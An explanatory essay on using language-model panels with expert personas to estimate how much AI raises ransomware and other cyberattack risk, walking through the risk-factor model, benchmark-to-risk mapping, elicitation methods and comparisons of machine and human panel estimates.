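# Language models as surrogate experts for estimating AI risk from benchmark scores

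## What is being estimated, and why ask a language model?

Quantitative models of AI misuse estimate how much extra harm attackers could do with the help of an AI system. Their builders break an attack into steps, ask experts how an AI of a given ability would change the chance of success at each step, and multiply the answers to get an expected loss per year. Few people know both AI and the relevant kind of attack well enough to answer, and there are hundreds of questions. Since 2025, researchers have therefore also asked these questions of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and compared the answers with those of human experts.

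One such question concerns a criminal group that has found a small company with a known security flaw in an internet-facing program. Without useful help from AI, the group gets into the company's network in about 60 out of 100 attempts. How many attempts out of 100 would succeed if the group had an AI that could solve a series of computer-security exercises, ordered by difficulty, up to and including one about a flaw in the web server Gunicorn?

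In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (the ransomware study for short), Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) put questions of this kind to nine cybersecurity experts and a language model. The study responds to how AI companies now handle such dangers. A company typically sets a capability threshold and adds certain safeguards if its system passes a certain test. Murray and colleagues object that such a threshold measures ability, not harm, so nobody can tell how much a safeguard lowers the risk or whether it lowers it enough. An estimate in dollars per year would at least be an estimate of harm, even if the first estimates are poor.

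### From attack steps to a yearly loss

The question concerns a scenario in which about ten people, with roughly $1 million in resources, attack small firms with ransomware. They get the ransomware from a larger criminal operator in return for a share of the takings, and carry out the break-ins themselves. Their targets are companies with 75 to 250 employees and yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million. They enter through an unpatched flaw, copy sensitive files and encrypt the company's systems. Then they demand money for the decryption key and for keeping the stolen files private.

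A risk model breaks a scenario like this into quantities, called risk factors, that multiply to an expected yearly harm:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

An "attacker" in this formula is a group of about ten people. For a world in which AI gives criminals no useful help, Murray and colleagues assume 10 groups, 200 attempts per group per year, a 6.4 percent chance of success and about $0.8 million of harm per success. That gives 2,000 attempts a year, about 128 successful attacks and about $102 million in losses.

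The chance of success is itself a product. MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do, lists 14 kinds of objective, and the ransomware model keeps the 11 whose failure would sink this particular attack. Two of them, scouting for targets and acquiring tools, count as certain. The other nine are getting in, running malicious code, gaining administrator rights, mapping the network, spreading to other machines, gathering files, keeping a line open to the malware, moving the files out and encrypting what is left:

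0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.064

Each figure is conditional on success at the step before. If sᵢ is success at step i, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁). For instance, the 65 percent for spreading to other machines is the chance for a group that has already mapped the network. Conditioning on one earlier step is enough because an attack in this model stops at its first failure, so a group that has mapped the network must also have got in, run its code and gained its access rights.

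Harm per success has two parts. Recovery costs the victim about $650,000. About 30 percent of victims pay a ransom, on average $550,000, which comes to $165,000 when spread over all successful attacks.

A risk factor's baseline is its value when attackers have no useful AI help, and its uplift is the change from that baseline when they have an AI of a stated ability. If an AI raised the chance of getting in from 60 to 90 percent and changed nothing else, the chance of a complete attack would rise from 6.4 to 9.6 percent, and the yearly loss from $102 million to about $153 million. An AI could also draw in new groups of attackers, let each group attack more often, or find files that victims will pay more for. Each of these effects would multiply the yearly loss further.

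The baselines are partly judgments too. To get ten groups, Murray and colleagues started from an assumed 700 ransomware affiliates worldwide and estimated that about 200 were groups of the right size. They then assumed that 40 percent of those attack firms like the ones in the scenario, that 40 percent of the remainder both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 percent of what is left enter through a software flaw. Their range is 1 to 40 groups. For attempts per year, they chose 200 after three rough calculations gave 150, 350 and 400. To check plausibility, they scaled the model up to all affiliates and got about $600 million a year in ransom payments, compared with the $813 million that the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. The scaling assumes that every criminal earns about the same, so the check could only have caught a gross error.

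The experts answer under two further assumptions: attackers have unrestricted use of the AI, as if it had no safeguards, and defenders do not adapt. Both raise the estimated harm. The risk model also leaves out any link between the chance of success and the number of groups. This probably lowers the estimate, because easier attacks would presumably attract more criminals.

### The benchmarks and the gap they leave

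The ransomware model uses two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI systems, to estimate how capable the attackers' AI is. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of "capture the flag" contests, in which security specialists attack purpose-built systems. The tasks cover cryptography, web security, reverse engineering, forensics and exploitation, and the time the fastest human team needed to solve each one is a natural measure of its difficulty. BountyBench has 40 real flaws from bug bounty programs, under which software makers pay outsiders to report security holes. An AI can try to detect, exploit or patch a flaw, and Murray and colleagues used the detection tasks, which are the hardest. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so they had a language model rank the tasks in several ways, merged the rankings and asked a cybersecurity expert to check a sample.

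The experts then consider a series of capability levels, each defined by the hardest benchmark task that the attackers' AI can solve. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) specify in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the companion paper on method, that the AI solves this task more than nine times in ten, also solves the easier ones, and mostly fails on anything harder. They also encourage experts to infer what else an AI of that ability could do. The highest level represents saturation, where the AI solves every task in the benchmark.

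Real systems don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. In October 2025 the best BountyBench result known to Murray and colleagues came from OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, running on the model o3. It had detected five flaws, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st on their difficulty list of 47 tasks (slightly longer than the official 40). To place this result on their scale, they added up the ranks, which gives 113, and then counted up from the easiest task for as long as the sum of the ranks stayed at or below 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 sum to 105, so they treated Codex as an AI that solves the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of those 14 and three much harder ones.

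Ten risk factors in the ransomware model vary with the AI's ability. Murray and colleagues held a step constant if its baseline was 85 percent or more, because that left little room for uplift. They tied each of the other steps to whichever benchmark seemed closer to it.

| Risk factor | Baseline | 5th to 95th percentile | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | 1–40 | BountyBench |
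| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75–500 | BountyBench |
| Getting into the network | 60% | 25–90% | BountyBench |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20–90% | BountyBench |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% | BountyBench |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 50–80% | Cybench |
| Encrypting the systems | 80% | 60–90% | Cybench |
| Getting the victim to pay | 30% | 15–50% | Cybench |
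| Ransom when the victim pays | $550,000 | $50,000–$400,000, averaged over all successful attacks | Cybench |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $300,000–$1.5 million | Cybench |

Some of these pairings are loose. A cryptography puzzle has little to do with ransom negotiation, and several of the human experts said they found it hard to generalize from one to the other.

The larger difficulty is that a benchmark score measures how an AI performs on test tasks, while the formula needs the success rate of criminals against companies. Murray and colleagues knew of no verifiable data, as of December 2025, that connect the two. Attackers do not publish their failures, and victims often don't notice or disclose attacks. A controlled uplift study, in which people attempt an attack with and without AI, would come much closer to measuring the real success rate. But such studies are expensive, and their results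 apply to one AI system that a better one soon replaces. Some attackers can't be studied this way, since nobody can recruit a state's best cyber unit for an espionage experiment. Reports of real incidents involving AI are still too scarce for statistics. Companies and regulators also often want to know what a future system will do, which no study of existing systems can measure. Somebody therefore has to judge what a given score implies about real attacks.

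### How a human panel answers

Expert elicitation refers to structured procedures for getting numerical judgments from experts where data are missing. The best known is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. As *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes it, experts first answer alone and in writing, with reasons. A facilitator then sends them an anonymous summary of where they agree and disagree, including the outliers' arguments. The experts revise their answers, and the process repeats until the answers settle. Anonymity and written reasons make it harder for one confident person to sway the group.

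The ransomware study used a variant called the IDEA protocol, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It differs from the classic method mainly in that the experts talk to one another. In the first round, each expert works alone and gives four numbers for every question: a best guess, the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two bounds. An expert might give a best guess of 70 percent, bounds of 55 and 85 percent, and 80 percent confidence in that range. People asked for a 90 percent interval, for example, tend to make it too narrow. Letting them choose the bounds first and then state their confidence is meant to reduce this.

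The panel then met in an online workshop, where superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting, led a discussion of the estimates and the reasons behind them. The experts often disagreed about where the bottleneck in an attack lies. When discussing the number of groups, for example, some argued that AI doesn't remove the main obstacle to becoming a ransomware affiliate, which is getting a criminal operator to accept you (one operator, LockBit, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin). Others thought that newcomers could do without an operator by using old, freely available ransomware code, but the response was that victims pay gangs with a name and a reputation. Benchmark scores can't settle this kind of dispute. After the workshop, the experts gave a second and final round of estimates, again alone, and Murray and colleagues combined these by fitting distributions to them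 and simulating the whole model.

### What the answers cost

Ten risk factors at five capability levels make 50 questions. Each question asks for four numbers, so an expert supplies 200 numbers in each of two rounds, plus a written reason for each estimate. The companion paper by Murray and colleagues puts the burden at up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model. Lorenz and Fritz, who later analyzed the panel's written reasons, found that 13 percent of the boxes for them were empty.

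Recruitment was even harder. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They call the nine a convenience sample, and people who agree to a month of estimation may well differ from the 34 who did not join. The panel had time for only one scenario. The study's eight other scenarios include invoice fraud by an amateur, the sale of stolen passwords, sabotage of electric utilities and espionage against an arms maker. For all eight, a language model alone estimated the AI uplift, and one human expert checked the values for anything implausible. The accuracy of machine estimates therefore already matters for most of the published results.

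Other industries have paid human experts for their estimates. For its assessment of five nuclear power plants, published in 1990, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission called on several hundred experts over several years. According to Lorenz and Fritz, an ordinary Delphi study with three rounds takes three to four months, and its experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. They then repeated the ransomware study with language models asked to answer as an expert would. Five simulated experts, each given a short professional biography in the prompt, estimated all ten risk factors in two rounds. The run cost $10.94 and took under 11 minutes with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. It cost $75.59 and took about as long with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

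The comparison somewhat overstates the models' advantage. Before Lorenz and Fritz ran their simulated panel, people had already written the scenario, researched the baselines, ranked the benchmark tasks and prepared the briefing, and a new scenario would need all of that again. Only the answering becomes nearly effortless. That still lets researchers update estimates as they go out of date. For example, the ransomware gang Cl0p, once known for stealing and encrypting data, now increasingly just steals it, so a model of its attacks needs new numbers. Reconvening nine specialists to provide them is rarely practical, but a simulated panel can be rerun the same afternoon with a changed assumption or a new benchmark.

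Murray and colleagues took some encouragement about the quality of the models' answers from 2024 work by Danny Halawi and coauthors, in which language models made reasonable, though not fully accurate, forecasts of future events. Lorenz and Fritz point out that forecasts, unlike these risk estimates, can eventually be scored against outcomes. The chance that a hypothetical group with a hypothetical AI breaks into a typical small firm is a rate under stated assumptions, so no single attack, successful or not, shows whether an estimate of it was right.

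## How does a language model produce an estimate?

A language model will give a number in answer to almost any question, so its estimate depends heavily on what people give it beforehand. Two groups have described these inputs in detail. Murray and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the ransomware study. Lorenz and Fritz repeated that study with their procedure, Scalable Delphi, using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Both groups took a general-purpose model, the base model, and prompted it to answer as a particular kind of expert, without training it for the task. A base model prompted in this way is a machine estimator, and the description of the expert in its prompt is its persona. Both groups used panels of five estimators that shared a base model but had different personas.

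### Putting the benchmark tasks in order

Each question describes the attackers' AI by the hardest benchmark task it can solve, which requires ranking the tasks by difficulty. Cybench's tasks come from four hacking competitions, so the human contestants' solve times effectively rank them. According to *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, the first human team to solve a task took anywhere from 2 minutes to 25 hours.

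Murray, Papadatos and colleagues order the Cybench tasks by this first solve time, though they expect it to be noisy. A tedious task can take a long time without being hard, and the fastest team may not resemble an average one. In the pilot for their study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), for example, experts thought that one task, Unbreakable, had taken contestants longer than its technical difficulty warranted.

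BountyBench has no such record, and the size of the bounty is not always a good guide to difficulty. The language model that ranked its tasks did so in four ways:

- It gives each task a difficulty score on its own, with examples of easy and hard tasks as anchors.
- It estimates how long a human would need for each task.
- It picks the easiest task from the full list, removes it, and repeats this until the list is empty.
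- It does the same starting with the hardest task.

The four rankings will disagree in places, and Murray and colleagues merge them by Borda count, a voting method from the 18th century. Each ranking gives a task points for its position, and the totals set the final order. Here is an invented example with three tasks, in which 1 point means easiest and 3 means hardest:

| Task | Score | Human time | Easiest first | Hardest first | Total |
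|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a password left in a settings file | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Trick a database into revealing its contents | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Exploit an error in how a program handles memory | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 11 |

The database task comes out in the middle, although one ranking puts it last and another puts it first. A Borda count uses only positions, so it ignores how far apart two tasks are. If the model scores the database task at 40 out of 100, the memory task counts as one place harder whether its score is 41 or 95. This affects the earlier conversion of the five flaws that OpenAI's Codex had detected into "the 14 easiest tasks", because the sum behind it treats every step in the ranking as equally large.

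In the companion paper on method, Murray and colleagues report high agreement between such merged rankings and those that experts made by hand.

Even so, a language model helps to build the scale that language models then use for their estimates, and five of the ten risk factors in the ransomware model depend on BountyBench. If the ranking model overrates the difficulty of one flaw, it places that flaw too high in the order. An estimator that makes the same mistake will also overestimate the ability of an AI that finds the flaw. Because the two errors match, the estimates look orderly. Human experts might notice the problem, since they read the task descriptions, but eight of the nine scenarios had no human panel.

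Asking about all 40 tasks would take too long, even for a panel of language models, because the panel has thousands of values to supply. About five tasks per benchmark therefore represent the capability levels. In the companion paper, Murray and colleagues choose tasks at regular intervals along the ranking, then check each one's neighbors. If a neighbor would add a skill that the sample lacks, they swap it in, and they widen the search until the sample is varied enough. The ransomware study represents its five Cybench levels with the tasks Urgent, Primary Knowledge, Partial Tenacity, Shuffled AES and Randsubware, from easiest to hardest.

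### Five invented experts

If one model answers the same prompt five times, its answers will probably be similar. The members of a human panel give varied answers because they have had different careers, and prompting the model with different personas is an attempt to imitate that variety.

One persona in the companion paper is a "red team operator", someone companies pay to attack them as a test. Its description is six short lines that give the operator a name, a focus (simulating adversaries and getting around security controls), a background working for Fortune 500 companies, knowledge of what works in real environments, a strong concern with stealth, and a habit of asking how hard an attack is to carry out. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote these profiles too.

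Earlier work led by Steve Barrett used 50 personas that were little more than job titles, such as an economist specializing in macroeconomics. Murray and colleagues thought 50 answers per question would be too slow and expensive for a study with so many questions. They instead used five cybersecurity personas with longer descriptions, which they hoped would draw more varied answers from each. For the same reason, they set the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to 1.0.

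Lorenz and Fritz adapted their personas from the ransomware study. Their panel consists of a defensive specialist with ten years in a security operations center, a malware analyst from an antivirus laboratory, an academic who studies AI security, a former intelligence officer who tracks threats, and a compliance officer. Unlike the red team operator, none of them breaks into systems for a living. This may not matter much, since the choice of base model affected the answers more than the choice of persona.

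### The prompts of the ransomware study

The companion paper includes the prompts for estimating a probability. For example, the model might estimate the attackers' chance of getting into the company's network when the baseline is 60 percent and the hardest task their AI can solve is the one about the flaw in Gunicorn.

Claude first receives a system prompt, a set of instructions that applies to everything that follows. In it, Murray and colleagues set the date to June 2025 and explain that a 20 percent chance means two times in ten. They ask for exact figures instead of round ones and discourage words like "roughly". They also include the sentence "Historically you have been overconfident", presumably to encourage caution. The prompt ends by casting Claude as a world-class expert in AI and cybersecurity at a workshop on AI-assisted crime.

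The next prompt leaves out the crime and asks Claude to list the steps and skills that the Gunicorn task requires and explain what makes it hard. Claude then considers what else an AI that reliably solves the task could do, and the simplest problems it would still fail to solve. Murray and colleagues added this stage because benchmarks often describe a task in a paragraph or even a single sentence, which gives little information about a task meant to represent an AI's whole range of ability.

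Claude's analysis then goes into the estimation prompt, together with descriptions of the criminals, their target, the attack and the step in question. The core question is how often attackers of this kind would succeed at the step if they had an AI for which the Gunicorn task was the limit. The answer should be an average over many attempts, since both the criminals' skill and their victims' defenses vary. Claude works toward it in five stages:

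1. It restates the analysis of the task, and may criticize it, and considers what an AI at that level could do for this step.
2. It sets the lowest and highest plausible success rates.
3. It weighs the arguments and arrives at a first estimate.
4. It checks that estimate against the baseline. If the estimate were 75 percent, for example, Claude would ask whether a rise of 15 percentage points, or a quarter, seems reasonable, and whether 75 percent fits what happens in real attacks.
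5. It states a final estimate.

The fourth stage includes the question "Wait, does this actually make sense?" The language model has to question its own reasoning, whereas the superforecasters did the questioning in the human study.

The prompt also includes some arguments for the estimators to use. One is that an AI that is good at one task tends to be good at others, which favors a high estimate when the benchmark task and the attack step have little in common. Another, labeled "real-world friction", is that an AI's errors waste criminals' time and may go unnoticed, which favors a low estimate. In the espionage scenario, the estimators wrote that current AI tools would cause operational friction more than they would help, and the estimated risk fell below the baseline. They may have been right, but their answers don't amount to five experts reaching this conclusion independently, because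 the prompt had already suggested the argument.

Finally, Claude returns the same four numbers that a human expert gives, along with a short rationale. In an invented example, its answer with the red team operator's persona might be 72 percent, with a range of 62 to 84 percent and 80 percent confidence in that range. Claude repeats the process from scratch for each persona and capability level. It sees one benchmark task at a time, whereas the human experts saw all five together. This difference may affect how steadily the estimates rise with difficulty.

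### From five answers to a risk factor

The simplest way to combine five answers is to average them, and the companion paper does so for single estimates. If the best estimates were 66, 68, 70, 72 and 75 percent, the recorded value would be 70.2 percent.

An average discards the ranges, but the risk model needs them to show how uncertain the yearly loss is. Murray and colleagues therefore turn each estimator's numbers into a probability distribution, as they do for the human experts. For a probability, they use a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can skew to either side. They treat the best estimate as the peak of the curve because research on elicitation suggests that people find it easier to report the most likely value than the mean.

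For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of criminal groups, they use a relative of the beta distribution called PERT. It has a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b, and its mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6

If there were at least 1 group, at most 40 and most likely 10, the mean would be (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) / 6 = 13.5. The long upper tail pulls the mean above the best guess. Murray and colleagues search for the a and b that best fit an estimator's stated confidence, rather than using its lowest and highest plausible values, because the estimator is less than certain that the truth lies between those values.

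The last step is a simulation. The computer picks one of the five estimators at random, draws a value for every risk factor from that estimator's distributions and multiplies the values into a yearly loss. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of losses. All the values in one draw come from the same estimator because its answers are probably correlated. An estimator that gives a high estimate of how much AI helps with getting in may also give a high estimate of how much it helps with gaining administrator rights. Mixing values from different estimators would make estimates that are high or low across all factors look rarer than they are.

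Murray and colleagues stopped after one round of estimates. In early experiments they combined the five answers and ran another round, but this didn't significantly change the quality of the results. They note that most human Delphi studies do benefit from further rounds.

### Adding a mediator and a second round

Lorenz and Fritz stay closer to a human Delphi study. They write an estimate as

q̂ⱼ⁽ʳ⁾ = M(Q, E, πⱼ, F⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾)

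Here q̂ⱼ⁽ʳ⁾ is the estimate that panelist j gives in round r, and M is the base model. The estimate depends on the question Q, the evidence E, the panelist's persona πⱼ and the feedback F from the previous round. Round 1 has no previous feedback, so F⁽⁰⁾ is empty. The ransomware study's procedure fits the same formula if r = 1 and E includes Claude's own analysis of the benchmark task.

The feedback comes from a mediator, which is also a language model. It receives the first-round estimates and the reasons for them, without the personas' names, and writes a neutral summary of the spread of the estimates, the main arguments for higher and lower values, and the points on which the panelists agree or differ. The mediator must not recommend a value. Each panelist then reads the summary and revises or confirms its estimate, with a brief justification.

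The panelists never talk to one another, and nobody challenges weak arguments, so the procedure is more like the classic Delphi method than the IDEA protocol that the nine human experts followed, which includes a live workshop. Lorenz and Fritz chose two rounds to match the human studies they were repeating, but used only one round when they tested their panels on questions with known answers.

The pilot covered only one quantity, the chance that an attacker succeeds in developing malware, at five capability levels. Lorenz and Fritz's rerun of it took 55 calls to the model, 11 for each level: five first answers, one summary and five revisions. With GPT-5.1, the rerun cost $1.69 and took five minutes.

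For the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz gave each panelist the human experts' workshop sheets as evidence. They used 100 calls to obtain 500 estimates, one for each combination of ten risk factors, five capability levels, five panelists and two rounds. A single answer must therefore have covered several capability levels, unlike in the ransomware study's own machine panel.

Each of their panelists keeps a record of its conversation as it moves from one risk factor to the next, because the human experts also knew their earlier answers. The estimate depends on this record too, although the formula leaves it out. Keeping the record should make a panelist's answers more consistent with one another, but an early misunderstanding can then carry over into later answers. Lorenz and Fritz treat this as a setting, so an analyst can keep the record or wipe it between questions, depending on whether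 coherence or independence matters more.

The panel's figure is the mean of the last round's estimates, or the median where a few very high values would distort the mean. The ransomware study used medians.

### One ransom estimate, from the sheet to the panel

The risk model has a separate factor for the 30 percent chance that a victim pays the ransom, so the panelists should start from $550,000, the average payment among victims who pay, and estimate how much an AI would add. But they could also read the workshop sheet as setting the starting point at $165,000, the average over all successful attacks. That figure already includes the chance of payment, so the risk model would count it twice.

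At the lowest capability level, where the attackers' AI can solve only the task called Urgent, the five Claude Opus 4.1 panelists gave these first-round answers:

| Persona | First estimate of the ransom |
|---|---|
| Defensive specialist | $575,000 |
| Malware analyst | $175,000 |
| AI security researcher | $180,000 |
| Threat intelligence analyst | $170,000 |
| Compliance officer | $170,000 |

Only the defensive specialist had started from the intended figure. The mediator reported a minimum of $170,000, a mean of $254,000 and a maximum of $575,000, and added that one expert's estimate was notably higher than the rest. In the second round, the defensive specialist cut its estimate to $275,000 on the grounds that it had been an outlier.

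The mediator could hardly have prevented this. Lorenz and Fritz found the $165,000 starting point in the panelists' reasoning traces, the working text a model produces before its answer. The written rationales contained only points such as modest increases and slightly better identification of valuable data. The summary draws on the rationales, so it never showed the panel the actual cause of the disagreement. A human facilitator could have asked the experts which figure they had started from.

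With GPT-5.1 as the base model, the first round was much the same. The defensive specialist answered $560,000 and the other four between $171,000 and $180,000. This time, the malware analyst included the arithmetic with the 30 percent in its rationale. In the second round, the defensive specialist kept its interpretation and explained that the others were probably mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

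Neither response made much difference to the panel's figure. The median of the Claude panel's first-round answers is $175,000. If the defensive specialist's revision were the only change, the median would stay the same and the mean would fall from $254,000 to $194,000. A median limits the effect of one extreme answer, but here the unusual answer was the only one based on the intended reading of the question.

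## Do machine estimates of attack-step probabilities match those of human panels?

Language models' estimates of the chance that a single attack step succeeds are usually close to those of at least some human experts. But only two human studies allow a comparison, and in both, people and models started from the same baseline. In the first study, the pilot, the experts split into two camps, so a model could hardly agree with all of them.

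### Five experts, one step

The pilot concerned a criminal group that sends targeted phishing emails to an S&P 500 company. The experts estimated the chance that the group would develop and deploy malware once its phishing had worked. They gave an estimate for each of five Cybench tasks, assuming that task was the hardest one the group's AI could solve. Professional forecasters in another study had put the chance at 25 percent for a group without AI.

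Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts to the workshop. Eleven accepted, but two dropped out beforehand. Of the nine who attended, two left after the first hour, and Murray and colleagues later discarded the answers of two others, who had misunderstood the question. That left five people who answered for all five tasks and two who answered for only the first two. One of the nine attendees, Pierre-François Gimenez, is also a co-author of the pilot.

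The online workshop lasted two hours. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read a description and write down a first estimate, five minutes to discuss it, and two and a half minutes to settle on a final one. They did this in two separate groups, with colleagues from the same organization split between them. These are the averages of their final estimates:

| Hardest task the AI can solve | Fastest human team | Panel A | Panel B |
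|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28.3% | 27.0% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 41.5% | 27.7% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39.0% | 30.0% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58.3% | 33.0% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 71.7% | 38.0% |

The panels agree on the easiest task, analyzing a malicious script. From the second task on, every member of panel A gave a higher estimate than every member of panel B. For Frog WAF, which requires getting past a web application's firewall, the three remaining members of panel A estimated 70, 70 and 75 percent, and the two remaining members of panel B both estimated 38. The average of all five is 58 percent, more than ten points from any expert's estimate.

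Panel A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so an AI that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Its members also thought that the harder tasks came close to the constraints of real malware development. Panel B argued that the tasks are isolated puzzles, whereas real malware development involves many connected problems at once. Its members added that few people know how to use a language model effectively for this kind of work. One of them said they could not solve the Pickle Jail task in four hours, but still raised the estimate only to 33 percent, because "building LLM tools is still hard".

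I think these five opinions are closer to two independent ones, since the members of each panel discussed every task before giving their final answers. On the first task, one member of panel B lowered their estimate from 75 percent to 30 percent after the discussion. By the last task, another wrote that the discussion had changed the question they were asking, from whether a task was hard to whether it resembled a real network. If Murray and colleagues had divided the same people into different panels, the two curves might have looked quite different.

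Some of the disagreement may also come from the wording of the questions. The experts asked how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve the task every time or only once. The later studies specified more of these details. In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one of the builders of the later risk models says that experts often interpret even very narrow questions differently.

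### The same questions for GPT-5.1 and Claude

Lorenz and Fritz put the pilot's questions to two machine panels, one running on GPT-5.1 and the other on Claude Opus 4.1. The prompt stated the same 25 percent baseline. They compared panels by mean absolute difference, the average size of the gap between two panels across the five tasks. The two human panels differed by 1.3, 13.8, 9.0, 25.3 and 33.7 percentage points, an average of 16.6.

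GPT-5.1's estimates differed from panel A's by 5.0 points, while Claude Opus 4.1's differed by 12.8 points and tended to be higher. Lorenz and Fritz point out that GPT-5.1's estimates are closer to panel A's than the two human panels' estimates are to each other.

GPT-5.1's estimates also differ from panel B's by at least 11.6 points, since they are 5.0 points from panel A's, which are 16.6 points from panel B's. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than either human panel. Someone convinced by panel B's argument would therefore conclude that both models overestimate how much AI helps attackers.

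Changing the personas doesn't reproduce this split. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced their five security-specialist personas with five identical superforecasters, the estimates moved by an average of 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.1. Changing the base model moved the estimates further. The two models' estimates are 5.0 and 12.8 points from panel A's, so they differ from each other by at least 7.8 points.

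### Why the models overrated Unbreakable

The largest gap between the models and the people was on Unbreakable, the middle task. Players have to make a Python program read a file, even though the program rejects digits, square brackets and words such as "import". The models estimated that the criminals, with an AI that could do this, would have a 51 to 61 percent chance of success, while the human panels estimated 39 and 30 percent.

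The fastest human team took about three times as long on Unbreakable as on Network Tools, which suggests that Unbreakable is much harder, but panel A did not believe this. One member called Unbreakable more tedious than creative, and another worried that solve time was a misleading measure of difficulty. Of the three members who answered for both tasks, two gave a lower final estimate for Unbreakable and one gave the same estimate. Lorenz and Fritz describe the human estimates as rising steadily with difficulty, but panel A's average fell from 41.5 percent for Network Tools to 39.0 percent for Unbreakable.

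Lorenz and Fritz suggest that the inflated solve time may explain the models' higher estimates. This is plausible, since each task's description states its solve time. Another possible explanation is that the models kept their estimates consistent with their earlier answers, which remained visible as they went through the tasks in order of difficulty. This could have discouraged a lower estimate for a supposedly harder task. Some of the human experts said they felt the same pressure to go a little higher each time. Repeating the estimates without that solve time, or with the tasks in random order, would help separate these explanations and cost very little.

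The Unbreakable task accounts for about half of the gap between GPT-5.1 and panel A, or more. The gap averages 5.0 points over five tasks, or 25 points in total, and at least 12 of those come from Unbreakable. On the other four tasks, GPT-5.1 differed from panel A by at most about 3 points on average.

### How hard is it to get within five points?

One way to judge these distances is to see how well a simple rule would do. Suppose an estimator knows nothing about computer security. It answers 25 percent for the easiest task and adds 10 points for each harder one, giving 25, 35, 45, 55 and 65 percent. Here is how this rule and a few others compare with panel A, using the averages above:

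| Estimator | Average distance from panel A |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5.0 points |
| Start at 25%, add 10 points per task | 5.2 points |
| Start at 25%, add 15 points per task | 9.2 points |
| Start at 25%, add 5 points per task | 12.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 12.8 points |
| Answer 50% every time | 14.3 points |
| Panel B | 16.6 points |
| Answer 25% every time | 22.8 points |

The straight line with steps of 10 does about as well as GPT-5.1. Even a constant estimate of 50 percent for every task is closer to panel A's estimates than panel B's are. So it is very easy for an estimator to be closer to a human panel than the panels are to each other.

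The comparison is a bit unfair to GPT-5.1, because I chose the steps of 10 after seeing the answers. Steps of 5 or 15 would have done much worse, and GPT-5.1 had to estimate how steeply to rise without seeing panel A's estimates. But an estimator given the baseline and the order of the tasks has little else to decide besides how much each step up in difficulty adds.

The expert panels disagree about how much the probability rises from task to task. Panel A's estimates rise by about 11 points per task and panel B's by about 3. A straight line that starts at 25 percent and adds 3 points per task is within 1.1 points of panel B's estimates on average. We can therefore use the pilot to see which panel a model's answers resemble, but it helps little in deciding which panel is right.

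### The ransomware study

The second, broader comparison is in the ransomware study, where Murray and colleagues compared a machine panel running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with nine human experts. Six of the ten risk factors are probabilities, and each was estimated at five capability levels, giving 30 pairs to compare. The machine estimates were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, and never more than 15 percent away. The two groups disagreed much more about numbers of attackers, amounts of money and total risk.

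The 6 percent is probably a relative difference, not one in percentage points. In the same passage, Murray and colleagues report gaps of up to 70 percent for counts and dollar amounts, and a percentage gap in dollar amounts can only be relative. If the human panel estimated a probability of 70 percent, a relative gap of 6 percent would be about 4 percentage points, and the maximum gap of 15 percent would be about 10.

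That sounds small, but the estimates themselves don't move very far. Here are the machine panel's most likely values for the six probabilities, first for the best AI of October 2025 and then for one that solves every task in the benchmark:

| Step | Baseline | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
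| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting the systems | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Getting the victim to pay | 30% | 34% | 30% |

For the AI of October 2025, these values differ from the baseline by an average of 11 percent in relative terms, or about 6 percentage points. For the AI that solves everything, the average is 13 percent, or about 8 points. A typical gap of 6 percent between people and machines is therefore about half as large as the effect in the machine panel's estimates. If Murray and colleagues meant 6 percentage points, the gap would be about as large as the effect for the AI of October 2025.

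In an invented example, the baseline probability is 60 percent, the experts estimate 70 percent with AI and the model estimates 66 percent. These estimates differ by only 6 percent. But the study is trying to measure the uplift from AI, and the model's estimate of 6 points is 40 percent lower than the experts' estimate of 10. Comparing whole probabilities hides much of this disagreement because both estimates start from the same 60 percent baseline, which the experts and the model were given.

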